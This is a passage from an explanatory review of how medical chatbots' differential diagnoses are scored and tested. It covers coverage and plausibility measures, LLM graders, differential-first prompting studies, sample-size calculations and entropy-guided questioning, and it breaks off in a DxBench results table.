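Suppose the reference for the hip patient has eight plausible diagnoses. Fat embolism and pneumonia are highly likely, pulmonary embolism and heart attack are cannot-miss, and the other four are heart failure, blood loss, a drug reaction and a partly collapsed lung. (This reference is invented to show the arithmetic.)

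A chatbot lists fat embolism, pulmonary embolism, heart failure, a drug reaction and a panic attack. Four of the five are plausible, and the list includes one of the two highly likely diagnoses and one of the two cannot-miss diagnoses. The chatbot then adds pneumonia, heart attack, asthma, tuberculosis and lung cancer.

| | List of 5 | List of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
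| Coverage of likely diagnoses | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 |
| Coverage of cannot-miss diagnoses | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 |
| Match if she has a fat embolism | Yes | Yes |
| Match if she has pneumonia | No | Yes |

The last two rows show the results of checking only whether the final diagnosis is on the list. The longer list can never score lower on that check, because it contains every diagnosis on the shorter one. Its three added implausible diagnoses affect only the plausibility score.

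Plausibility alone has the opposite bias. A chatbot that listed only "fat embolism" would score a perfect 1.0 while omitting both cannot-miss diagnoses, so researchers need to report plausibility and coverage together. All four measures also ignore order, so a heart attack listed tenth counts as much as one listed first, even though a worried reader might not read that far.

### What happened when Li and colleagues used these measures

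The cases came from a website where licensed doctors answer patients' questions. Li and colleagues used an AI filter to find patients who had explicitly asked for a diagnosis, which left 2,697 questions. Five models answered each question five times. The doctors' original replies were scored the same way.

| | Plausibility | Coverage of likely | Coverage of cannot-miss | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
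| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% | 64.0% | 32.6% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 74.3% | 44.3% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 67.9% | 34.0% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.1% | 65.5% | 33.3% | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 65.2% | 27.4% | 4.7 |
| Doctors on the website | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% | 2.2 |

GPT-5-mini wrote by far the longest lists and, as in the worked case, had the best coverage and the lowest plausibility. It still left out more than half of the cannot-miss diagnoses. List length does not fully explain coverage, because Claude Haiku's lists were slightly longer than those of three other models but covered the fewest cannot-miss diagnoses.

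The doctors were writing short replies to patients and may have considered diagnoses they did not mention, so their low coverage does not mean they would have missed these diseases.

Li and colleagues then had a model rewrite each question in neutral, third-person clinical language, leaving out emotion and irrelevant detail. All five models wrote shorter lists for the rewritten questions, with higher plausibility and lower coverage. GPT-5-mini changed most. Its lists shrank from 7.5 candidates to 3.4, plausibility rose from 78.1% to 87.9%, and coverage of cannot-miss diagnoses fell from 44.3% to 25.3%.

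Li and colleagues attribute the change to how patients phrase their questions, but the rewriting also changed what the patient was asking. Every rewritten version ended with "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the rewriting instructions ruled out asking for a list of possibilities. A chatbot that gives fewer candidates in response is following the request. The final question is probably not the whole explanation, though, because changing only the tone also had an effect.

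Li and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4.1-mini to include dangerous possibilities. The lists then covered more of the cannot-miss diagnoses, but their average length grew from 3.8 candidates to 8.4. The researchers considered the longer lists much less useful in practice and left the instruction out of their main tests. A developer who adds a similar line to a differential-first prompt should expect the same trade-off.

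All of these figures depend on reference sets that AI models wrote. Two clinicians independently checked the sets for 50 questions and marked diagnoses to remove or add.

| Reference set | Both removed something | Both added something | At least one removed something | At least one added something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 8% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Plausible | 6% | 18% | 46% | 66% |
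| Cannot-miss | 2% | 20% | 16% | 56% |

The sets contained few diagnoses that both clinicians would remove, but they were often incomplete. For 10 of the 50 questions, both clinicians thought a cannot-miss diagnosis was missing, but they named the same one only once. Li and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the questions, many of which were too vague to support a firm differential. They suggest that asking for more information may be the better response to such questions, but their scoring does not count this in a response's favor.

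### Why another study reported failure rates above 80%

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work that publishes practice cases with answer keys. Each vignette has select-all-that-apply questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous topics. The models received more information at each stage, even if their earlier answers were wrong. Each model went through every vignette three times, and the study collected 16,254 responses.

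The models' failure rates were highest on differentials, often above 80%, and lowest on final diagnoses. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the stronger claim that all of the models failed on differentials more than 80% of the time. It also reports that they all got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time.

This study counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. An answer with six of the seven correct diagnoses failed, as did an answer with none.

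If a response counts as correct only when every option is judged correctly, a model that performs fairly well can still have a very high failure rate. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it will fail about 80% of the time. A question about the final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so a fully correct response is much easier.

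Rao and colleagues also calculated accuracy with partial credit, and the models did much better, averaging 81% to 90% across all the questions. Using a statistical model, they estimated that accuracy on differential questions was about 8 percentage points lower than on questions about tests and 21 points lower than on questions about final diagnosis. Differentials were still the weakest area, but by a smaller margin than the failure rates suggest.

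The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, combines accuracy in the five areas. Rao and colleagues plotted the five figures around a pentagon and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area for perfect scores. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the pentagon, this is equivalent to:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

Because the formula multiplies accuracies together, a model with 85% in every area scores only 0.72. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, and they are not the share of questions each model got right. The accuracies must also have allowed partial credit, because Grok 4 would have needed about 45% on differentials to reach 0.78 even with perfect marks in the other four areas.

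Rao and colleagues see the gap between differentials and final diagnoses as evidence of a flaw in how models reason. They think models settle on a single answer too soon, while clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them. They found the same weakness in an earlier study of ChatGPT and conclude that general-purpose models are not ready to advise patients without supervision.

Their data support only part of this. A model could fail a differential question by choosing too few options, which would fit premature closure, or too many, which would be the opposite problem. The failure rate does not show which happened. No clinicians took the test, so it cannot show that they would have done better, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design it for that comparison.

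The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which may also have lowered the scores, although some of the models are built to reason without them. Models that their developers had optimized for reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, compared with 0.67 for the rest. One medical student scored each response by matching the model's free text to the answer options, so we don't know how often a second marker would have disagreed.

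However, the vignettes are public, and any model that saw them in training would have had an advantage. Differentials were still the weakest area, even with partial credit. The newest models in the study included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and developers have released newer ones since.

### Who does the marking

Grading by clinicians is slow and expensive, so many studies use an automated grader, a language model that judges whether a list contains the reference diagnosis. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (2024), an early test of this approach, had two physicians and GPT-4 check the same lists. A third physician settled disagreements between the first two.

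To compare markers, researchers often use Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two radiology specialists who marked 600 answers agreed on 95.7% of them. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so their κ was 0.90. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

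Graders do best on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), they only had to do tasks such as extracting diagnoses from a reply or finding a diagnosis's position on a list. A clinician checked their work and found precision of 0.95 or higher (few false identifications) and recall of 0.96 or higher (few misses). Agreement falls as questions get broader, including among clinicians.

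| What the marker decides | Graders and clinicians (κ) | Clinicians and each other (κ) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer option a diagnosis matches | 0.72 | 0.75 | *ROUNDS* |
| How close the best candidate is, on Bond's scale | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.68 | Buckley and colleagues |
| How good the whole differential is, from 1 to 5 | 0.22 | 0.15 | Bassett and colleagues |

Values of κ from different studies are not strictly comparable, and the last figure for clinicians needs particular caution because it comes from only 30 cases and the second group of specialists saw the reference answers but no information about the patients. Still, *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern between two automated graders. They agreed with a κ of 0.86 on whether the main diagnosis was correct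 and 0.82 on its rank, but only 0.37 on whether the differential was complete.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.47 to 0.71 between LLM graders and physicians on diagnosis and safety, close to the 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. Better graders alone can't solve this problem, because there is no settled human verdict for them to match. The disagreement also gives researchers a practical reason to prefer top-k accuracy, because scorers can agree on it, even though it favors long lists.

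Graders can also be consistently harsher or more lenient than clinicians. The three that Bassett and colleagues used were about one point stricter than the specialists on a five-point scale. Buckley and colleagues had three graders and a group of physicians score the same answers to *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. The physicians gave an average of 88% of the available marks, GPT-5 gave 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 4.6 71%. A study graded by GPT-5 and another graded by Claude could therefore report scores nine percentage points apart for equally good chatbots. On emergency department cases, however, Claude gave higher marks than the physicians.

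*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each quality it scores, since a grader that recognizes correct diagnoses may still judge safety poorly. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model on physicians' scores. On the journal cases, its scores were within one point of the physicians' on Bond's scale 92% of the time, the same rate as between physicians. This test is lenient because it counts a 4 and a 5 as agreement, even though only a 5 means the list had the right diagnosis.

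A grader trained on physicians' scores may also pick up their leniency. In one case, the trained grader gave full marks to a list of thyroid and heart rhythm disorders, but the patient had an abnormal passage between her esophagus and the sac around her heart. The passage was a complication of treatment for an irregular heartbeat.

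## Does writing a differential first make the final diagnosis more accurate?

The most direct test so far found no clear gain in accuracy for GPT-4 and a loss for GPT-3.5. Other studies report gains of up to 18 points, but they changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of writing a differential, researchers have to keep the model, the cases and the marking the same and change only the instruction.

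### A differential compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning

Savage and colleagues, who wrote the two prompts for the hip patient, came close to testing this. They expected prompts modeled on doctors' reasoning to beat a chain-of-thought prompt. They used US medical licensing questions that ask for a diagnosis, 95 to develop the prompts and 518 to test them. The questions were given without the answer options, so the model had to name the disease itself. Besides the differential-first prompt, they wrote prompts for three other styles of reasoning: linking findings to diseases (intuitive), working out what has gone wrong in the body (analytic) and updating a probability (Bayesian).

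Two physicians marked each answer blind, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted any answer that was as correct and specific as the official one. The first two agreed on 97% of GPT-3.5's answers and 99% of GPT-4's. Savage and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using only the chain-of-thought and differential-first prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, licensing questions | GPT-4, licensing questions | GPT-4, journal cases |
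|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 46% | 76% | 38% |
| Differential-first | 38% | 78% | 34% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% | not tested |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% | not tested |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% | not tested |
| Effect of differential-first prompt, in points (confidence interval) | −8.9 (−14 to −3.4) | +2.2 (−2.3 to +6.7) | −4.2 (−11.4 to +2.1) |

The drop for GPT-3.5 is too large to be due to chance. For GPT-4, the results on the licensing questions are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost seven points. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a gain of two or three points could be real and would matter to patients. The results on the journal cases suggest a loss, but are even more uncertain. Savage and colleagues chose the differential-first prompt for those cases because it had scored highest on the licensing questions. When several scores are this close,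 the highest is often partly due to luck, so a weaker result on the journal cases is not surprising.

On one test question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave the same diagnosis with the differential prompt as with the chain-of-thought prompt. The question concerns a 30-year-old woman with a fever and cough who had recently hiked in Mississippi. A sample from her lungs contains a fungus, and the expected answer is histoplasmosis, a fungal infection found in that region. GPT-3.5 listed five candidates in its differential but left out histoplasmosis, and it chose coccidioidomycosis, a different fungal infection. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it gave the same wrong answer under its common name, valley fever. GPT-4 included histoplasmosis in its differential and chose it, as it did with the chain-of-thought prompt.

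The wording of the prompt may explain some of GPT-3.5's drop. In the 2023 preprint of the study, Savage and colleagues published their draft prompts with GPT-3.5's scores on the 95 development questions. The differential-first prompt they selected scored 33, while the ones they selected for intuitive and analytic reasoning scored 39 and 40. However, two pairs of drafts differed only in whether they asked for a differential first, and adding that request raised the score from 38 to 39 in one pair and from 30 to 35 in the other. These differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign in them that asking for a differential was itself harmful. The researchers developed all the prompts on GPT-3.5, so a differential-first prompt written for GPT-4 might have done better.

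Savage and colleagues offer three explanations for why GPT-4 did not improve:

- GPT-4 may reason differently from people and so gain nothing from their strategies.
- It may reach its answer in some other way and then write an explanation in the requested format.
- It may already have been as accurate as the information in the cases allowed.

The last explanation is hard to apply to the journal cases, where GPT-4 was right only 38% of the time. The second fits the evidence that altering a model's reasoning often leaves its answer unchanged. The first holds only if a differential would have helped a doctor, but in Lambe and colleagues' experiment, listing alternatives did not make medical students more accurate. GPT-4's result may therefore be similar to the human one.

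A physician could still use the written reasoning to spot answers that are more likely to be wrong, though most patients could not. In the study, two physicians read the first 100 of GPT-4's differential rationales without seeing the question, the correct answer or the mark. They found false logic or inaccuracies in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones. If GPT-4 is right 78% of the time, its answer is wrong about half the time when the rationale has a visible error and about a tenth of the time when it doesn't. The physicians did not review chain-of-thought rationales, so the study doesn't show that errors are easier to spot in a differential.

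Savage and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and the GPT-4 available in 2023. Developers have replaced both models several times since, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Why another experiment found a 15-point gain

*Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023) reports that a prompt built around a differential raised accuracy by 15 points, and by as much as 18 points for patients whose first symptom differed from the one in the prompt's examples. Both this experiment and Savage and colleagues' used text-davinci-003, so the choice of model does not explain the large difference between their results.

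In this experiment, the model interviewed a simulated patient for up to eight turns and then gave a diagnosis. The same model played the patient from a script. With the differential prompt, the model summarized the evidence and ranked the possible diagnoses before each question, then asked one that would narrow them down. With the standard prompt, it asked questions and gave a diagnosis without writing any reasoning.

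This baseline probably accounts for much of the gain. The differential prompt had to beat no written reasoning at all, while Savage and colleagues' had to beat a chain-of-thought prompt. Their study includes figures for both comparisons with the same model:

| Prompt for text-davinci-003 | Accuracy on licensing questions |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 31% |
| Differential-first | 38% |
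| Chain-of-thought | 46% |

The differential-first prompt appears to improve accuracy by seven points over a direct prompt, but it does worse than a chain-of-thought prompt. The direct prompt had no worked examples, so the seven-point gain is not due to reasoning alone. Still, the table shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether writing a differential first appears to help or harm.

Each prompt in the interview experiment included two sample conversations. In the differential version, the doctor's turns also showed the evidence and a ranked list, so the model received demonstrations of reasoning as well as an instruction to reason. Both sample patients had a cough as their first symptom, but the gain also appeared among 200 patients who started with breathlessness or a runny nose, so the model was not just copying the cough cases.

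Examples in a prompt can affect a model's answers in ways unrelated to reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical model answered 47.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly when asked directly. A chain-of-thought prompt lowered this by 5.7 points and worked examples by 11.9, partly because the model began to favor answers in certain positions. Savage and colleagues' thin sample differentials may likewise have led GPT-3.5 to list diagnoses and pick one without comparing them.

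The range of possible diseases was also narrow. The simulated patients came from DDXPlus, a dataset with 49 diseases, and the experiment sampled only three opening symptoms. A short differential can include a good share of the diseases in such a dataset that cause a cough, but a much smaller share of the possibilities for a real patient, or for a licensing question that could be about almost anything. The sample differentials may also have shown the model what kinds of disease names the dataset uses.

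Writing a differential also affected the questions the chatbot asked. A physician compared 40 pairs of conversations without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and judged the questions from the differential prompt more useful in 35 pairs. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from collecting better evidence. Savage and colleagues' test could not show this benefit, because their models received all the findings at the start.

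*Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs* (Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger baseline, but its results are still difficult to interpret. It compared two prompts for Llama-2 models, each with five worked examples. One had the models work through the patient's history one piece at a time, adding and removing possible diagnoses. The other was a chain-of-thought prompt that had them accept or reject each answer option in turn.

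| Test | Llama-2 size (parameters) | Adding and removing diagnoses | Accepting or rejecting options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,273 multiple-choice questions | 7 billion | 40.6% | 41% |
| | 70 billion | 50% | 52% |
| 500 questions without options | 7 billion | 83% | 56% |
| | 70 billion | 87% | 84% |
| 25 cases from doctors' own practice | 7 billion | 88% | 90% |
| | 70 billion | 82% | 86% |

The only large gain is for the smaller model on questions without options. The rival prompt was designed for questions with options, so removing them put it at a disadvantage. The scoring also changed, from the share of correct answers on multiple-choice questions to the share of responses that final-year medical students agreed with, considering both the reasoning and the answer. The small model is unlikely to have become twice as accurate when it lost the options, so the students probably marked generously.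 Nachane and colleagues suggest instead that wrong options mislead models, which may be part of the explanation.

Scoring can also make a differential seem to improve accuracy when it doesn't. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, a study of brain scan reports, found that asking for three diagnoses instead of one raised accuracy from 87.1% to 97.6%. But a correct diagnosis in any of the three positions counted, so the longer answer had more chances to be right. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested GPT-4 on 20 radiology cases, asking for a single diagnosis, a differential with five candidates, or step-by-step reasoning. It got 15 cases right with a single diagnosis and 16 with step-by-step reasoning. With a differential, it got 13 right if only the first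 candidate counted and 16 if any of the five did. The same differentials therefore scored worse or better than a single diagnosis depending on the scoring rule, though differences of one to three cases could easily be chance.

### Checking the list after writing it

A differential-first prompt leaves the model free to list several diseases and then ignore most of them. Some systems add a separate step that checks each candidate. One is Dual-Inf, which *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes. It works in rounds:

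1. One copy of the model reads the case and writes a differential, with the findings that support each candidate.
2. A second copy takes each candidate and recalls the findings it usually causes.
3. A third copy compares these with the case. It deletes mistaken support, adds findings that the first copy overlooked, and flags candidates with fewer than three supporting findings.
4. The first copy reconsiders the flagged candidates, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

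For the hip patient, the second copy would list the usual signs of fat embolism and the third would check her case for them, much as a doctor would.

Zhou and colleagues tested Dual-Inf on 560 written cases with an average of about 4.6 reference diagnoses each. With GPT-4, its accuracy was 53.3%, compared with about 44.0% for a chain-of-thought prompt and 45.3% for a prompt adapted from Savage and colleagues. These figures measure how many diagnoses on the list were correct. The reference diagnoses are not ranked, so the study cannot show whether Dual-Inf would choose the right final diagnosis. Every method also had to produce a differential, so the study tests whether checking a differential improves it, not whether writing one makes the final diagnosis more accurate.

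The preprint *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) includes an ablation for GPT-4. An ablation removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes.

| Version of Dual-Inf | Accuracy of the list |
|---|---|
| Writes a list only | 44.3% |
| Adds the third copy's check | 44.9% |
| Adds the check and the recalled findings | 45.3% |
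| Adds the check and repeated rounds | 49.7% |
| Full system | 53.3% |

Working backward from each disease to what it usually causes added less than half a point when the model had only one attempt, but 3.6 points when it could revise its list. The step seems to help mainly when the model can use the results in a later attempt.

Repeated calls to the model might also explain part of the gain. Dual-Inf can call the model 15 times for one case, while a chain-of-thought prompt needs one call. Zhou and colleagues also tested self-consistency, which generates several independent answers and keeps the most consistent one. With five answers per case, it raised accuracy from about 44.0% to 47.2% without any checking step. *AI Consilium* warns that researchers can't credit a system's structure for a gain if the system also uses more calls or writes more text. A fairer test would give self-consistency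 as many calls as Dual-Inf.

The rule about supporting findings could put patients at risk, because Dual-Inf might remove a cannot-miss diagnosis that has only one or two findings in its favor. In one published example, a young man has chest pain and breathlessness after a car crash. Dual-Inf replaced a bruised lung with bleeding around the lung, and its score improved because the new diagnosis matched the reference list, but a doctor could reasonably have kept both.

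Several systems from 2026 also use a second agent (a copy of the model with its own role) to challenge the list. Lv, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested one of these systems, DxChain, on hospital records in *Thinking Like a Clinician*. In DxChain, an "angel" argues for a doubtful diagnosis, a "devil" looks for evidence against it and for overlooked alternatives, and a judge then keeps, changes or discards the diagnosis. Lv and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-4.1-mini and 1,000 patients with heart disease.

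| System | Main diagnosis correct | Overlap with all reference diagnoses (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74.1% | 32.0% |
| Plus a summary of the patient's history | 75.4% | 39.0% |
| Plus planning | 86.7% | 44.5% |
| Plus debate | 86.3% | 47.5% |

F1 combines how many of the reference diagnoses the system finds with how many of its own diagnoses are correct. The debate improved the list as a whole, but the main diagnosis was correct in four fewer cases. These patients had about 14 recorded diagnoses each, so correcting the rest of the list could improve F1 substantially. The large improvement in the main diagnosis came with the planning stage. That stage also added searches, similar past cases and specialist agents, so the ablation cannot show how much planning itself contributed.

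*HeartAgent* (2026) found a larger benefit from review. In relative terms, removing its general examiner lowered top-3 accuracy by an average of 9.5% (about six percentage points), and removing its specialist reviewer lowered it by 4.9% (about three points). Removing the system's curated medical knowledge lowered accuracy as much as removing the examiner. This resembles the result with students, who improved when a checklist supplied the right diagnosis but hardly at all when they wrote their own list. However, the experiment measured whether the correct diagnosis was among the first three candidates, so a reviewer could raise the score without improving the first choice.

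Another approach is to change a detail of the case and see whether the diagnosis still fits. For the hip patient, an agent might remove the spots on her chest and check how far the probability of fat embolism falls. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), removing this step cut accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%. The comparison used only 30 cases, so the drop amounts to six fewer correct diagnoses. This suggests the step is worth testing on more cases, but the sample is too small to reliably estimate how much it helps.

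### Do reasoning models still need the instruction?

A reasoning model may compare alternatives without being told to, so prompting it to write a differential first may add less. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) gives an early sign of this. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, a prompting method that combines step-by-step reasoning, selected examples and repeated answers with the options shuffled. Medprompt had already cut errors on one set of medical exam questions by nearly half. *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024) notes OpenAI's advice that chain-of-thought prompts and worked examples may not improve o1, because it already reasons before answering.

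*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones on tasks that involve drawing inferences from clinical statements.

| Reasoning model | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 22.8% | 22.3% |

Only DeepSeek R1 improved, and the test had just 40 items. In Lv and colleagues' much larger test, a chain-of-thought prompt barely changed GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the main diagnosis, which went from 77.9% to 78.3% on heart cases and from 88.2% to 87.7% on abdominal ones. A general instruction to reason seems to improve accuracy little in models that already reason.

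Asking for a differential is more specific than asking for reasoning, though, and a model can reason at length without producing one. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* found that DeepSeek R1 wrote longer reasoning than Gemini 3 Pro but was right less often on questions without answer options (80.9% compared with 88.9%). R1's errors included overthinking, circular logic and missing differentials. Telling R1 to list alternative diagnoses might have prevented some of the missing differentials, but the study did not test this.

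Other recent prompt comparisons leave the same gap. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) tested variants of Medprompt on clinical decisions and concluded that prompt engineering does not always improve performance. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* found no overall difference in accuracy between the methods it compared. Rao and colleagues found higher scores for reasoning models, but they were comparing different models, so their results do not show the effect of an instruction.

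None of these studies tests a current reasoning model on the same cases with and without a differential-first prompt and scores only the final diagnosis. Without that comparison, there is no good basis for claiming that the instruction makes today's leading models more accurate, or that it has become useless.

### How many cases would settle the question?

Suppose a differential-first prompt really does raise accuracy from 76% to 78%, about the difference that Savage and colleagues saw with GPT-4. A small study could easily miss this or even find the opposite. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If each prompt gets a different set of cases, the number needed is approximately:

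cases per prompt = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 6,900 cases per prompt, or nearly 14,000 in all.

Using the same cases for both prompts is more efficient, because hard cases then affect both scores equally. Only cases that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them:

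cases needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of cases where only one prompt is right ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The confidence interval in Savage and colleagues' preprint implies that, for GPT-4, one prompt gave a right answer and the other a wrong one on about 17% of the licensing questions. The differential-first prompt corrected roughly 47 wrong answers and made roughly 36 right answers wrong. If the prompts differed that often, a study would need about 3,300 cases to detect a two-point gain in accuracy. If they differed on only 10% of cases, it would need about 2,000.

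The same formula gives the smallest gain that a study of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting, again assuming 17%:

| Cases given to both prompts | Smallest gain it can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 points |
| 300 | 6.7 points |
| 500 | 5.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.7 points |
| 3,300 | 2.0 points |

Savage and colleagues had 498 usable answers from GPT-4 on the licensing questions, so they could expect to detect a gain of about five percentage points but not a gain of two. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing four prompts, which raises the smallest gain they could expect to detect to about six points.

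Running each case several times can reduce the number of cases needed, because some differences between prompts are random variation in the model's answers, but the cases still need to be varied. Zhou and colleagues averaged five runs and reported a range of 5.5 to 6.2 points for Dual-Inf's advantage over self-consistency. That range is so narrow that it probably reflects variation between runs on the same 560 cases, and results on new patients could differ by more.

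A large enough test is feasible. Lv and colleagues' two hospital datasets contain 4,761 and 2,400 cases, and either would be large enough if the prompts differed on only 10% of cases.

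## Does keeping a differential help a chatbot ask better questions?

Chatbots diagnose more accurately when they interview patients properly, but there is little evidence that keeping a running differential improves the interview. In the largest trial so far, chatbots that worked through a doctor's standard questions did about as well as chatbots that chose their own questions to narrow the possibilities.

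Most of the experiments on final diagnoses gave the model all the findings at the start. But the hip patient's daughter would begin with only a sentence or two, and the chatbot would have to decide what else to ask.

### How a differential can pick the next question

In principle, a chatbot can use a differential to calculate which question to ask next. It gives each candidate diagnosis a probability and measures the overall uncertainty. For each question it could ask, it estimates how much uncertainty would remain on average after the answer. It asks the question that would leave the least, updates the probabilities, and repeats until one candidate's probability passes a threshold.

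The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the candidates' probabilities. The entropy is 0 when the chatbot gives one candidate a probability of 1, and 1 bit when it gives two candidates a probability of 0.5 each.

Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chatbot considers asking about a symptom that 90% of people with A have, but only 10% of people with B or C. The chance of a "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities after each answer.

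| | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| After "yes" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| After "no" | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.34 |

The two answers are equally likely, so the expected entropy is the average of 0.57 and 1.34, or about 0.95 bits. Asking about a symptom that is as typical of C as A's symptom is of A, and as rare in the other two, would leave about 1.13 bits. Asking about a symptom that is equally common in all three would leave the full 1.49. The chatbot should therefore ask about A's symptom.

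If the threshold is 0.6, a "yes" ends the interview with A at 0.9. After a "no", B leads with only 0.54, so the chatbot asks another question, this time about a symptom that 90% of people with B have and 10% of people with A or C. A "yes" raises B to 0.91 and a "no" raises C to 0.69, so the interview ends either way. (This assumes that, within each disease, having one symptom does not make the other more or less likely.)

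Entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are, so it can fall almost to zero while the true diagnosis is missing from the list. It also treats every candidate as equally important. If the patient says "yes" to the first question, the chatbot stops with C at 4%, even if C is a cannot-miss diagnosis. In that case, it might have been better to ask about C's symptom.

### Building the method into a model

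Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, trained a model called DiagnosisGPT to interview patients in roughly this way. Before each reply, the model works through five steps, which together make up a "chain of diagnosis":

1. It summarizes the symptoms so far.
2. It retrieves a few likely candidates (three in the published conversations) from a database of 9,604 diseases.
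3. It compares each candidate with the symptoms.
4. It writes down its confidence in each one, with the figures adding up to 1.
5. If the highest confidence is above a threshold, it gives that diagnosis. Otherwise, it asks about one more symptom.

The training data came from 48,020 invented patients. GPT-4 created five for each disease, using encyclopedia entries, and then wrote the interviews. Two physicians checked 100 of the patients and thought six might be wrong.

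Chen and colleagues used entropy only to prepare these training interviews. They took possible questions from the invented patient's other symptoms, plus one that GPT-4 suggested, and picked whichever reduced entropy most. Most of the options were symptoms the patient was already known to have, so the questions were chosen with hindsight. The finished model does not calculate entropy, but has learned to imitate these questions.

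Their formula also differs from the example above in that it measures the entropy after adding the symptom to the patient's record, as if the answer were "yes", instead of averaging over "yes" and "no". By that measure, the question about A would remove 0.92 bits instead of 0.53. Asking about a symptom found in 5% of people with A and nobody with B or C would get the best possible score, because a "yes" would leave only A. But the answer would almost always be "no", so the expected entropy would fall by less than 0.03 bits.

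In tests, DiagnosisGPT's uncertainty fell only slightly as it asked more questions. Average entropy was 1.467 in the first round and 1.369 in the fifth, and most of that drop came after the first question. The maximum for three candidate diagnoses is 1.58 bits, so the model's confidence was still spread widely among them. If the later averages include only unfinished interviews, they leave out the cases that were easiest to resolve, and the true drop was larger.

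### Models that have a list but don't ask

Chen and colleagues compared DiagnosisGPT with other models on DxBench, a set of 1,148 cases they took from real online consultations, and on two smaller sets, Muzhi (142 cases) and Dxy (104 cases). Each model saw the patient's main complaint and a short list of possible diseases. For DxBench, the list had three diseases, including the right one. The model could ask up to five questions before choosing a diagnosis. GPT-4 played the patient and could answer only "yes" or "no".

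| Model | Questions per DxBench case | Accuracy without questions | Accuracy with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 60.1% | 62.5% |
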